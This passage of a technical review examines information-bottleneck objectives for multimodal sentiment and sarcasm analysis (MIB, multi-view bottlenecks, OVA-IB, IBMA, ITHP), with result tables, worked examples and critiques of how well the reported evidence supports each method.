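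The second bottleneck in C-MIB penalizes noise that gets past the first, along with redundant information that L-MIB would leave in the fused vector. However, useful evidence is also penalized at both stages. Storing the clash between words and tone takes two bits before fusion and one after, so C-MIB drops it at β above one third, the lowest threshold of the three versions. In the laughter example, the text cue stays in its own branch until β reaches 0.278 but leaves the fused representation at 0.072, just as in E-MIB. The laughter passes both bottlenecks, each of which rewards the model for keeping it.

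### Gains over a model without the penalty

Mai and colleagues trained all three versions on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI with concatenation fusion and β = 0.001. For comparison, they also trained E-MIB without the KL term.

| Model | MOSI Acc2 | MOSI Acc7 | MOSI MAE | MOSEI Acc2 | MOSEI Acc7 | MOSEI MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8 | 46.6 | 0.737 | 84.4 | 52.1 | 0.603 |
| E-MIB | 85.3 | 48.6 | 0.711 | 85.4 | 53.2 | 0.588 |
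| L-MIB | 84.6 | 45.8 | 0.732 | 85.7 | 54.1 | 0.600 |
| C-MIB | 85.2 | 48.2 | 0.728 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 0.584 |

E-MIB also beat TFR-Net, the strongest earlier model on CMU-MOSI, by 6.0 points of Acc7. But the version without the penalty was already 4.0 points ahead of TFR-Net, so most of the lead came from something other than the bottleneck.

The cleanest test of the penalty compares E-MIB with the same model without it. On CMU-MOSI, E-MIB's Acc2 is 2.5 points higher, a net gain of about 17 of the 686 test clips. Because both models were tested on the same clips, the standard error of that gain depends on how often their predictions differed. If they differed on a tenth of the clips, the gain would be about two standard errors.

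Results also vary randomly between training runs, and the tables in Mai and colleagues' paper give no intervals. *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of this variation. It reports five runs of a newer model, which averaged 89.0% on CMU-MOSI with a 95% interval of ±0.97 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for single runs and about 1.1 points for the difference between two single runs. By this estimate, a gain of 2.5 points is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The differences among E-, L- and C-MIB on CMU-MOSI, at most 0.7 points, could easily be due to chance.

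CMU-MOSEI provides better evidence because its test set is almost seven times as large and the newer model's interval was only ±0.35. The gains are smaller, between 1.0 and 1.8 points, but all three versions beat the unpenalised model on Acc2, Acc7 and MAE.

L-MIB and C-MIB add decoders as well as the penalty, so comparing them with the unpenalised model does not isolate the penalty's effect. C-MIB with β set to zero keeps the decoders and scores 83.8 on CMU-MOSI, a point above the unpenalised E-MIB. The penalty itself therefore accounts for perhaps 1.4 points of C-MIB's 2.4-point gain, or about ten clips.

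### The choice of fusion method

The MIB objective works with any fusion method, and Mai and colleagues tested each of its three versions with five. Addition and multiplication combine the vectors entry by entry. Graph fusion treats each modality as a node in a network and passes information along the connections. The figures are Acc2 scores.

| Fusion | MOSI: E-MIB | MOSI: L-MIB | MOSI: C-MIB | MOSEI: E-MIB | MOSEI: L-MIB | MOSEI: C-MIB |
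|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 85.3 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| Addition | 84.3 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Multiplication | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Tensor fusion | 85.0 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Graph fusion | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Product of experts | – | 84.3 | – | – | 85.2 | – |

C-MIB has the best average on both datasets (85.2 and 86.0) and L-MIB the worst (84.6 and 85.3). Mai and colleagues attribute L-MIB's lower scores to its fused vector, which is not penalised, feeds the prediction directly and may still be redundant. C-MIB beat E-MIB under all five fusion methods on CMU-MOSEI, but under only three on CMU-MOSI. The ranking may also depend on the text encoder. When Jiang and colleagues re-ran the three versions with a stronger encoder, L-MIB had the best Acc2 on CMU-MOSI and C-MIB the worst.

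Mai and colleagues also argue that C-MIB benefits most from elaborate fusion because it removes noise from each modality before the noise can spread. The Acc2 results on CMU-MOSI fit this argument, where tensor fusion raises C-MIB from 85.2 to 86.0 and lowers E-MIB from 85.3 to 85.0. But the same change lowers C-MIB's Acc7 from 48.2 to 46.7, and on CMU-MOSEI it raises C-MIB's Acc2 by only 0.1. The explanation is plausible, but these results support it only weakly.

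Product of experts, the last row of the table, was the usual way to combine modalities in earlier bottleneck models. It treats each modality's Gaussian as an expert opinion and weights it by its precision, the reciprocal of the variance. For one latent dimension,

μ = (Σₘ μₘ/σₘ²) / (1 + Σₘ 1/σₘ²), σ² = 1 / (1 + Σₘ 1/σₘ²).

The 1 in the denominators comes from the standard normal r(z), which acts as an additional expert with mean zero. Suppose the text has mean 2 and variance 0.1, the audio has mean −1 and variance 1, and the video has mean 0 and variance 1. Then the combined mean is (20 − 1 + 0)/(1 + 10 + 1 + 1) = 1.46, and the variance is 0.077. The text has ten times the weight of the audio. The penalty has removed all information from the video, which only pulls the result slightly towards zero.

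Weighting by precision assumes that a modality with a narrow distribution is more relevant to the label. Training encourages the encoder to narrow the distribution wherever precision improves prediction, so an audio branch that detects canned laughter could receive a large weight. Product of experts can down-weight an uninformative modality, but it has no mechanism for identifying a misleading one.

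Mai and colleagues conclude that product of experts performs worse than other fusion methods in L-MIB, but the evidence is thin. On CMU-MOSI, it has the highest MAE and ties with graph fusion for the lowest Acc2, 0.7 points (five clips) behind tensor fusion. However, it also has the best Acc7 of the six methods, at 47.2. On CMU-MOSEI, multiplication has a lower Acc2 than product of experts.

### How much compression, and whether it needs to be compression

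To see how sensitive the model is to β, Mai and colleagues trained C-MIB on CMU-MOSI with eight values.

| β | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc2 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| MAE | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.709 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.872 |

At β = 1, the penalty lowers Acc7 to 38.0, from 46.3 with no penalty. The exact objective would keep no information at that weight, but the model still gets four clips in five right. It is evidently not at the exact optimum, so the thresholds from the worked examples don't apply directly to these results.

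Varying β between 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 has little visible effect. The six Acc2 scores in that range average 84.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, less than one would expect from random seeds alone, so the best score, 85.7 at 10⁻⁵, is not evidence that 10⁻⁵ is the best weight. That weight is also a very light penalty, because storing 1,000 nats would add 0.01 to the loss, when the average prediction error is about 0.7. It can in principle still remove features unrelated to the label, because keeping them doesn't reduce the prediction error. But it is unlikely to discard anything that helps prediction even slightly, including a weak shortcut.

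The average gain over β = 0 is about one point. To find out whether the KL term in particular is responsible, Mai and colleagues replaced it with five other penalties, all of which push the compressed vector to be unlike its input:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two distributions across a batch, scored 84.6.
- Deep CORAL, which compares their covariances, scored 84.4.
- An orthogonality constraint, which penalises the dot product of the two vectors, scored 84.9.
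- Euclidean distance scored 84.6.
- Cosine distance scored 83.8, the same as no penalty.

The KL term scored 85.2 on the same measure, Acc2, and had the best Acc7. But the orthogonality constraint, MMD and cosine distance all had a lower MAE than the KL term, and all five substitutes had a higher correlation with the annotated scores.

Mai and colleagues take this as support for limiting what the representation keeps from the input. But a vector can be very unlike its input and still contain all of its information. For example, reversing the sign of every entry gives the greatest possible cosine distance and loses no information. So penalties that don't limit information scored within a few clips of one that does. Part of the benefit may come from regularisation in general, and information removal may contribute less than the theory suggests.

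*InfoEnh* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later method, filters each modality without a KL term. It keeps the k features with the highest learned weights and sets to zero any whose gate, a learned value between 0 and 1, does not exceed 0.5. A contrastive loss then pushes the filtered features to stay similar to the originals, which is roughly the opposite of penalising I(X;Z). Adding this module to four existing sentiment models improved Acc2 on CMU-MOSI by between 0.1 and 2.1 points, depending on the model and the treatment of neutral clips. The module also aligns the modalities' distributions, so the filter may account for only part of the improvement. Still, gains as large as MIB's on this dataset evidently don't require an information penalty.

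### Which modality loses information

Since text dominates these datasets, the penalty should matter most for audio and video. Mai and colleagues tested this by removing it from one modality of C-MIB at a time. Acc2 on CMU-MOSI fell from 85.2 to 84.4 without the penalty on text, and to 84.0 without it on either audio or video. They describe the drop for text as slight and the other two as significant, but the difference between 84.4 and 84.0 is less than three clips. MAE improved slightly, from 0.728 to 0.725, when they removed the penalty from either text or audio.

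They also trained models on subsets of the modalities, with and without the penalty.

| Input | Acc2 without penalty | Acc2 with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Audio | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| Video | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| Text and audio | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Text and video | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Audio and video | 54.1 | 58.6 |

The penalty helped in all six cases, and most in the models without text, but those models barely work. The correlation between predicted and annotated scores is 0.126 for the audio model, 0.060 for the video model, and 0.165 for the model with both modalities and the penalty. *Learning in Order!*, a 2024 paper on sentiment models, sorts the same test clips into 347 negative, 106 neutral and 233 positive. (Only 30 clips have a score of exactly zero, so its neutral class is wider than that.) By that count, a model that always predicts "negative" would score about 51% if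 neutral clips count as positive and 60% if they are left out. An improvement from 54.1% to 58.6% may therefore mean only that the penalty stopped the model from fitting noise.

The text model with the penalty scores 83.5, and the best three-modality model with concatenation scores 85.3. Voice and face together therefore add at most about 12 correctly classified clips in this setting, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty removes noise or nearly everything. The penalty also lowered Acc7 by about half a point in both modality pairs that include text.

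The most direct evidence about discarded information is the KL loss of each modality during training. In C-MIB, it fell steeply for audio and video and hardly at all for text. Mai and colleagues conclude that audio and video contain a lot of noise, which the method filters out while retaining useful information. The KL term is an upper bound on I(Xₘ;Zₘ), so the curves are good evidence that the audio and video representations retain less information about their inputs as training proceeds, but they don't show which information was discarded. The curves would look similar whether the model discarded a speaker's tone and kept canned laughter or did the reverse.

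Their visualisation of the test clips has the same limitation. Positive and negative clips form two distinct clusters with the penalty and are scattered without it. A cue that predicts the label in both the training and test clips would separate the clusters whether it was genuine or accidental.

### Emotion recognition and tissue images

Mai and colleagues measured C-MIB's accuracy separately for four emotions on IEMOCAP, a dataset of about 10,000 clips from ten speakers. C-MIB reached 89.2% for anger, against 89.0% for the best earlier model, and 87.6% for sadness, against 85.4%. On the emotion labels of CMU-MOSEI, C-MIB had the best average AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, but an earlier model had higher weighted accuracy (66.2 against 65.9). Neither test includes a version without the penalty, so the results don't show how much the bottleneck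 contributed.

*Learning Optimal Multimodal Information Bottleneck Representations* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2025), from another group, offers a more informative comparison. It proposes a bottleneck with a derived limit on β and uses the three MIB versions as baselines. On CREMA-D, where actors express six emotions through face and voice and there is no transcript, E-MIB reached 61.4% accuracy, L-MIB 58.1% and C-MIB 57.0%. Plain concatenation reached 53.2%, but a gated fusion method with no bottleneck reached 58.4%, so only E-MIB beat the best conventional method. The paper's CMU-MOSI table repeats the 2022 scores exactly, so it is not an independent replication.

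Wu and colleagues also tested the models on a task unrelated to sentiment, finding diseased regions in breast tissue from gene expression and microscope images. All three MIB versions did worse than concatenation, which had a mean AUC of 0.649. L-MIB scored 0.602, E-MIB 0.571 and C-MIB 0.498, no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the models trained only on healthy tissue. Features that would reveal a tumour then don't help reduce the training loss, so compression can discard them. But Wu and colleagues' own bottleneck, trained the same way, reached 0.754, so compression doesn't always fail on this task.

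## Constraints between modalities

MIB relies on the label to separate useful information from noise. Another family of objectives uses a second modality instead. For example, the model keeps what audio and video have in common and drops what only one of them has. This requires no labels, so a model can train on any clip with both sound and picture. But information counts as relevant if it appears in more than one modality, whether or not it helps predict the label.

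### The multi-view bottleneck

Federici and colleagues proposed the multi-view bottleneck in 2020. A view can be a modality or one of several versions of the same image. If an encoder computes Z₁ from X₁ alone, the identity for superfluous information also holds with the other view, X₂, in place of the label:

I(X₁;Z₁) = I(Z₁;X₂) + I(X₁;Z₁|X₂).

I(Z₁;X₂) is the information that Z₁ shares with the other view, and I(X₁;Z₁|X₂) is private to its own. The objective rewards shared information and penalises private information, treating both views alike. For each pair, training minimises

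−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β·½[KL(p(z₁|x₁) ‖ p(z₂|x₂)) + KL(p(z₂|x₂) ‖ p(z₁|x₁))].

Because the loss maximises I(Z₁;Z₂), it can safely use the lower bound that a neural estimator such as InfoNCE provides. Z₂ depends on the clip only through X₂, so I(Z₁;Z₂) can't exceed I(Z₁;X₂).

The bracketed term is a symmetrised KL divergence. The exact private information in Z₁ is the average KL divergence between p(z₁|x₁) and the best prediction of z₁ from x₂. The loss uses the other encoder's output, p(z₂|x₂), in place of that prediction. A substitute cannot lower the average, so the term is an upper bound on private information.

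The method discards private information without using labels, so it needs an assumption about where the label information is. Federici and colleagues assume that the views are mutually redundant, meaning I(Y;X₁|X₂) = 0 and I(Y;X₂|X₁) = 0. Each view alone must therefore predict the label as well as both together. One of their tests fits this assumption well, because the views are a sketch and a photograph of the same kind of object, and the label is that kind.

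Sentiment data don't fit it. The models of Mai and colleagues barely worked without text, so with the features they use, text adds a great deal that voice and face don't provide.

The assumption can also hold between one modality and each of two others without holding between those two, as a counterexample from Federici and colleagues shows. Adapted to sitcom clips, the counterexample treats words, face and tone as three independent bits and labels a clip sarcastic exactly when words and tone differ. Words and face are mutually redundant because even together they reveal nothing about the label, and the same is true of face and tone. Words and tone are not mutually redundant, because together they determine the label but neither reveals anything about it alone.

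### Essence and nuisance

Contrastive training, used in image–text models such as CLIP, pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. This raises a lower bound on the information the two representations share, but doesn't limit the information present in only one of them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, call the shared information the essence and the unshared information the nuisance.

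One study measured how much nuisance information survives by pairing simple images with lists of their properties and leaving one property off the list. If contrastive training removed information found only in the image, the image representation would contain nothing about the missing property. On one dataset, a linear classifier could still remove 77% of the uncertainty about an omitted shape, 66% for size and 16% for location.

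Their objective for each modality is I(Z₁;X₂) − β·I(X₁;Z₁). In training, this becomes the InfoNCE loss plus β times the squared distance between the two representations' means. The distance comes from the same KL divergence that Federici and colleagues use, with equal fixed variances.

This KL divergence bounds only the private part of I(X₁;Z₁), not all of it as Almudévar and colleagues state. If both modalities contain the same bit and both encoders store it in the same way, the KL divergence is zero but I(X₁;Z₁) is one bit. Their proof drops a term that it treats as a KL divergence, and therefore as non-negative, but the term can be negative because Z₁ and X₂ are dependent. The mistake does little harm to the method, because they want to remove private information.

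The penalty was tested on image captioning with COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to human-written captions. The retrieval columns show how often the model ranks the correct match first.

| β | CIDEr | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
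| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6 | 47.1 |

Moderate compression raised the caption score by 1.3 points, several times the reported spread of 0.2 to 0.3, but made retrieval worse. At β = 0.3, all three scores were lower than without the penalty, so the trained model was losing shared information too.

A larger β doesn't always remove more information. The contrastive loss has a temperature, which sets how sharply it separates the correct match from close ones. When Almudévar and colleagues made the temperature trainable, networks lowered it as β rose, and a lower temperature tends to preserve private information. At the highest β values, the representations kept about as much nuisance information as they did with no penalty, an effect the researchers call information homeostasis. A reported β alone is therefore weak evidence that a model discarded anything.

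### From pairs to many modalities

The simplest extension applies a bottleneck to each of the three pairs formed by text, audio and video. Zhang and colleagues introduced a pairwise bottleneck for sentiment analysis in 2022. Some papers abbreviate it as DIB, which also stands for the unrelated Double Information Bottleneck.

An objective that compares modalities two at a time can miss information that only several modalities together provide. Suppose words and tone are independent fair bits, and a smirk appears exactly when they differ. Any two of these three bits are independent, so an objective that keeps only what pairs share discards all three. But any two determine the third, so each modality shares one full bit with the other two together and has no private information.

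Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OVA-IB*, make this one-versus-all comparison. For M modalities, their objective is

(1/M) Σₘ [I(Zₘ; all other modalities) − β·I(Xₘ;Zₘ)].

The method estimates the shared part by projecting each embedding onto the space spanned by the others and training with InfoNCE on the similarity between the embedding and its projection. The penalty is the squared distance between an embedding's mean and the average of the others' means.

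The derivation repeats the error about the KL bound, and the effect is visible at β = 1, the weight Li and colleagues use on most benchmarks. At that weight, the written objective reduces to the negative of the private information, so an empty representation is already optimal. Training still works because the loss rewards shared information in full and its penalty omits a scale factor, so β has a different meaning in the loss than in the written objective.

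The squared distance is zero only if all the embeddings coincide. In the smirk example, the encoders see independent bits, so their embeddings can coincide only if they are constant. The trained penalty therefore discourages the encoders from keeping the joint information that the exact objective would preserve.

Li and colleagues trained encoders without labels, then trained a classifier on their outputs. The table gives accuracy on three of their tasks.

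| Task | Pairwise, no penalty | Pairwise, with penalty | *OVA-IB*, no penalty | *OVA-IB*, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI sentiment | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Emotional state from wearable sensors | 70.8 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Robot touch, five modalities | 93.0 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 95.9 |

Removing the penalty made *OVA-IB* worse on seven of eight benchmarks. The exception was CMU-MOSEI, the only one with text, audio and video of people speaking. Symile, a method that maximises the dependence among all modalities without compressing, did best there with 77.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to the dataset's pre-extracted features, which leave little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that little of the sentiment in these features appears in all three modalities. The pairwise penalty helped on six benchmarks and hurt on two. It quadrupled the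 error on one of those two, which involves predicting the position of an object that a robot pushes.

### Alignment with labels

Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *IBMA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combine a constraint between modalities with supervised training. For two modalities, the loss adds three prediction errors, one from each modality and one from the fused representation Z, to η times the sum of three terms:

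- I(X₁;Z₁) − I(Z₁;Z₂)
- I(X₂;Z₂) − I(Z₁;Z₂)
- I(Z;X₁) + I(Z;X₂) − I(Z;Y)

The expression for modality 1 equals I(X₁;Z₁|Z₂), the information in Z₁ that Z₂ lacks. It is never negative, and it is zero when Z₁ is empty. The alignment terms therefore only encourage discarding information, and the model keeps some because doing so reduces the prediction errors.

Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with learned prototypes, which are reference points in the representation space. They assign each clip to the prototypes in proportion to its closeness and estimate information from those assignments. This avoids assuming a shape for the distribution, but it measures only which prototypes a clip is near. With six prototypes, the estimate is at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, however much detail the representation contains.

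On CMU-MOSI, *IBMA* reached an Acc2 of 87.9, against 86.9 for the best baseline, a difference of about seven clips. The evidence for the alignment terms comes from medical images, where removing them lowered the mean AUC from 72.7 to 71.4 on one chest X-ray dataset and from 91.1 to 89.7 on another. The full model's spreads were 0.3 and 0.2, so the effect is probably real. The new estimator had an effect of about the same size. On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, it gave 65.4% accuracy, against 64.1% with CLUB and 63.9% with the usual variational bound.

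### What a shared-information constraint loses

Partial information decomposition, a framework that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, gives a precise account of the loss. It splits the information that two modalities have about the label into redundant (R), unique (U₁ and U₂) and synergistic (S) parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂.

These three equations have four unknowns, so the split also needs a definition of redundancy. Wen and colleagues note in their survey that competing definitions can give different numbers. Subtracting the third equation from the first gives I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S. Federici and colleagues assume that this quantity and its counterpart, U₂ + S, are both zero, so U₁, U₂ and S must all be zero.

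One-bit examples show what happens otherwise. In each, the label is a fair coin flip.

| Label | R | U₁ | S | I(X₁;X₂) | Label information the multi-view bottleneck keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ = X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Y = X₁, with X₂ unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Y = X₁ XOR X₂, with X₁ and X₂ independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

When Y = X₁ = X₂, storing the bit captures one bit of shared information and no private information, so the objective keeps it at any β. When Y is the exclusive or (XOR) of X₁ and X₂, which is 1 if the two bits differ, X₂ doesn't predict X₁, so storing X₁ captures one private bit and no shared information. Any positive β then removes X₁, and the label can't be recovered from what remains.

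*IBMA* does better on these cases because its loss includes the label. When Y = X₁, storing the bit lowers two prediction errors by one bit each and adds η to the penalty, so storing it minimizes the exact objective when η is below 2. For XOR, storing the bit improves only the fused prediction, so the threshold is 1.

In real speech, words and tone are neither identical nor independent. Suppose each is cheerful or gloomy equally often, they match on 80% of clips, and the 20% where they differ are the sarcastic ones. Neither modality alone gives any information about sarcasm, but together they give all 0.722 bits of the label's information. Words and tone share 0.278 bits, which are about the speaker's apparent mood, not sarcasm.

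The KL penalty between the text and audio distributions is especially damaging for sarcasm. Suppose both encoders represent cheerful as μ = 1 and gloomy as μ = −1, with σ = 0.5. The penalty is zero for a sincere clip, where the distributions coincide, but 2²/(2 × 0.25) = 8 nats for a sarcastic one, where the means are 2 apart. The audio encoder doesn't receive the words, so it can reduce this penalty only by representing cheerful and gloomy voices more similarly, which removes the contrast a classifier needs.

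Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, give another example, hateful memes, in which the picture and the caption can each be harmless while the combination is abusive. Evidence of sarcasm can also be mostly unique to one modality, as in the MUStARD++ clips where only the voice or face reveals it. Aligning voice and face with the text would tend to discard that evidence.

### Which shortcuts survive

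Constraints between modalities remove some shortcuts. If the colour of a wall predicts the label in the training clips but nothing in the words or voice predicts the colour, storing the colour does not improve the objective, so the model discards it for any positive β. A label-based bottleneck would keep the colour if it predicted the label well enough.

The canned-laughter example is less favourable. The text cue and the laughter agree on 77% of clips, so they share 0.222 bits and each has 0.778 private bits. The multi-view objective is symmetric between the two, so it cannot remove the laughter without also removing the genuine text cue. It keeps both when β is below 0.285 and drops both when β is higher.

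Now suppose the actors always pause for the laugh, so that laughter is fully shared between audio and video. When summed over the three pairs of modalities, the exact objective keeps everything for β below 0.571. For β between 0.571 and 1.285, it keeps the laughter and drops the text cue. It keeps the laughter shortcut because the shortcut appears in two modalities, regardless of how it relates to the label.

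Speaker identity is an even bigger problem. If a face and a voice each identify one of 64 equally common characters, they share all six bits of information about identity. A yes-or-no sarcasm label carries at most one bit, so the reward for storing identity is six times the largest possible reward for storing the label. Aligning the modalities strengthens a bias they share, and a classifier trained afterwards on these representations could easily learn that the character Dorothy is always sarcastic.

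Mismatched training pairs are another source of false sharing. *TIB* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of image–text models, finds that these pairs introduce spurious dependencies between modalities into standard bottleneck objectives, and it proposes fitting uncertain pairs less strongly. This makes sense for wrong captions, but in sarcasm data, a clip whose tone contradicts its words might be mistaken for a mismatched pair.

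### Keeping what the modalities don't share

One approach is to choose the method according to how much the views overlap. *On the Multi-View Information Bottleneck Representation* (Huang, El Gamal and El Gamal, 2022) gives one formulation for views with a lot in common, which forms a consensus among them, and another for views with little in common, which builds the representation through incremental updates. A designer still has to know which case applies, and for sarcasm it may differ from clip to clip.

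The survey by Wen and colleagues describes a proof by Liang and colleagues that contrastive learning performs worse as the label information unique to one modality grows. CoMM, a method by Dufumier and colleagues, therefore drops the assumption of mutual redundancy and aligns two altered versions of the whole multimodal input, so that redundant, unique and synergistic information can all survive. It assumes instead that the alterations preserve exactly the label information, I(X;X′) = I(X;Y). Ordinary alterations such as cropping or added noise are far from meeting this condition. They leave a spurious cue such as canned laughter audible in both versions, so alignment would preserve it along with the synergistic information.

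*InfMasking* builds on CoMM by hiding random parts of each modality's features before fusion and requiring the fused result to stay consistent with the unmasked version. The survey reports that this raised accuracy on a controlled synergy task from 71.4% to 77.0%. To encourage synergy, SynIB penalises predictions that stay confident when a modality is masked.

Many sentiment models give each modality a shared and a private representation. MISA, by Hazarika and colleagues, aligns the shared representations and pushes the private ones to be orthogonal to them, so that they don't repeat the same content. The classifier receives both, so evidence that appears only in the voice can reach the prediction. However, the private audio representation can also encode canned laughter, and separating shared from private content doesn't distinguish that laughter from a sarcastic tone. FactorCL, by Liang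 and colleagues, also learns shared and unique parts and uses an upper bound to limit what they retain, but it has no explicit term for synergy.

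## Two-layer and sequential bottlenecks

Objectives that align modalities usually treat them symmetrically. In contrast, the ITHP model from *Neuro-Inspired Information-Theoretic Hierarchical Perception for Multimodal Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes one modality as its only input and uses the others as training targets, one after the other. The design borrows from neuroscience research suggesting that the brain links the senses in a specific order, starting from a primary one.

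### One input and two latent states

The input is the prime modality, X₀. The second and third modalities are X₁ and X₂. The model works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses X₀ into a latent state B₀, which should stay informative about X₁.
2. Another encoder compresses B₀ into a smaller latent state B₁, which should stay informative about X₂.
3. A predictor estimates the label Y from B₁.

Xiao and colleagues put their multipliers on the relevance terms, so a large value means light compression. With r₁ and r₂ for those multipliers, the compression weights are 1/r₁ and 1/r₂. The two layers minimise

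L₁ = I(X₀;B₀) − r₁·I(B₀;X₁)

L₂ = I(B₀;B₁) − r₂·I(B₁;X₂),

and the loss for the whole model is

2/(r₁ + r₂) · (L₁ + λ·L₂) + α·L_task(B₁,Y).

Here λ balances the layers and α weights the prediction error. For sarcasm, Xiao and colleagues set r₁ = 32, r₂ = 8 and λ = 1, which gives compression weights of 0.031 and 0.125. For sentiment, they swap the values of r₁ and r₂.

The compression terms use the usual KL bound. For the relevance terms, one small network reconstructs the features of X₁ from B₀ and another reconstructs those of X₂ from B₁. A lower squared error counts as more information.

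The label appears only in L_task, so L₁ and L₂ reward keeping any information in the prime modality that helps predict another modality's features, even if it is irrelevant to sarcasm or sentiment.

### What cannot reach the prediction

The encoders see only the prime modality, so

I(B₁;Y) ≤ I(B₀;Y) ≤ I(X₀;Y).

Together, the three modalities carry I(X₀;Y) + I(X₁,X₂;Y|X₀) of information about the label, but the model cannot capture the second term, however well it is trained. That term covers what only X₁ and X₂ reveal, and what emerges only when they are combined with the prime modality, X₀. Xiao and colleagues confirm that the networks for X₁ and X₂ are inactive after training, so a sarcasm model that they describe as using video, text and audio classifies a new clip from its video alone.

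Suppose text is the prime modality and a clip is sarcastic exactly when words and tone clash. If the words alone carry no information about the label, neither does B₁, whatever the values of r₁, r₂ and α. When the sarcasm is only in the voice or face, as in some MUStARD++ clips, a text-first ITHP can use only indirect hints in the transcript.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a weak prime modality could be a problem, but argue that the relevance terms transfer complementary knowledge from the other modalities into the latent states. Those terms can help the encoder learn which features of X₀ to keep, which may help a lot when there are only a few hundred clips, but they cannot supply information that X₀ lacks.

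Information that only the prime modality has can survive, but the two layers penalize it without rewarding it. At the sarcasm settings, the factor 2/(r₁ + r₂) is 0.05, so storing one private bit in both latent states adds 0.1 to the exact loss. If that bit determines the label, keeping it lowers the prediction term by α, so the model should keep it when α exceeds 0.1.

The objective rewards storing information that the modalities share, even if it is irrelevant to the label. Suppose video is the prime modality, and face and voice each identify one of 64 equally common characters while the words do not. Storing the six bits of identity in both latent states adds a penalty of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and predicting the voice from them adds a reward of 0.05 × 8 × 6 = 2.4. The net reward is 1.8, while perfect prediction of a yes-or-no label adds at most α. At α = 1, encoding the character therefore improves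 the objective more than predicting the label does.

The order of modalities also determines which shortcuts a model can use. In the canned-laughter example, a text-first ITHP classifies clips without access to the laughter, so its accuracy stays at 80% even if the laughter becomes random. An audio-first ITHP has access to the laughter but not the text cue, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

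### Choosing the prime modality

For sarcasm, Xiao and colleagues chose video because its features scored best on their own and formed the longest vector, with 2,048 entries compared with 768 for text and 283 for audio. Vector length mostly reflects which network extracted the features, so it is weak evidence of how informative the features are. For sentiment, they assumed text was the most informative, followed by audio and then video.

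They also describe two ways to rank modalities automatically. One uses sample entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is, and puts the most unpredictable modality first. But random noise is also unpredictable, and the order of entries in a text embedding is arbitrary, so a high score need not mean useful content. The other greedily adds whichever modality most improves prediction. It assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a modality helps less the more the model already has. A clash between words and tone violates that assumption because each is useless without the other.

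Without a ranking of the modalities, one can train a model for each order. Xiao and colleagues did this on MUStARD with five-fold cross-validation. The table arranges their weighted F-scores by the modality the trained model receives.

| Input | Input alone | ITHP, better order of targets | ITHP, other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 67.5 | 75.2 (text, then audio) | 73.4 (audio, then text) |
| Text | 64.7 | 72.9 (video, then audio) | 71.7 (audio, then video) |
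| Audio | 64.8 | 71.5 (video, then text) | 70.6 (text, then video) |

The best order beat Castro and colleagues' model, which reached 71.5 with all three modalities as inputs. Each ITHP model receives only one modality after training, so the 6 to 8 points that each input gains must come from better use of its own features. Those features evidently contain more information about the label than the plain two-layer network in the "alone" column could extract from some 550 training clips. The extra targets and the compression may each have acted as a regulariser.

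The second layer seems to help here. ITHP with a single latent state and one target scored 71.6 for video with text, 70.3 for video with audio and 69.1 for text with audio. Adding the third modality and the second latent state raised these scores by 3.6, 3.1 and 2.6 points. The three comparisons use the same 690 clips, so they are not independent.

The score of 75.2 is the best from 36 combinations of r₁ and r₂, apparently chosen on the same folds used to compute it. The baseline figures also match those reported by Castro and colleagues for random folds, where video features may let a model recognise the characters. A model that reads only the video, and whose objective rewards predicting the voice from it, is especially vulnerable to that shortcut.

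The 36 combinations also show how accuracy changes with compression. With r₁ = r₂ = 2, a compression weight of 0.5 in both layers, accuracy was 60.7%, well below video alone. Raising only r₁ to 32 increased it to 74.2%, while raising only r₂ to 32 increased it to 69.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that text matters more than audio for sarcasm. The order of the layers could also explain the difference, because B₁ receives only what B₀ has kept, so no setting of the second layer can recover what the first discarded.

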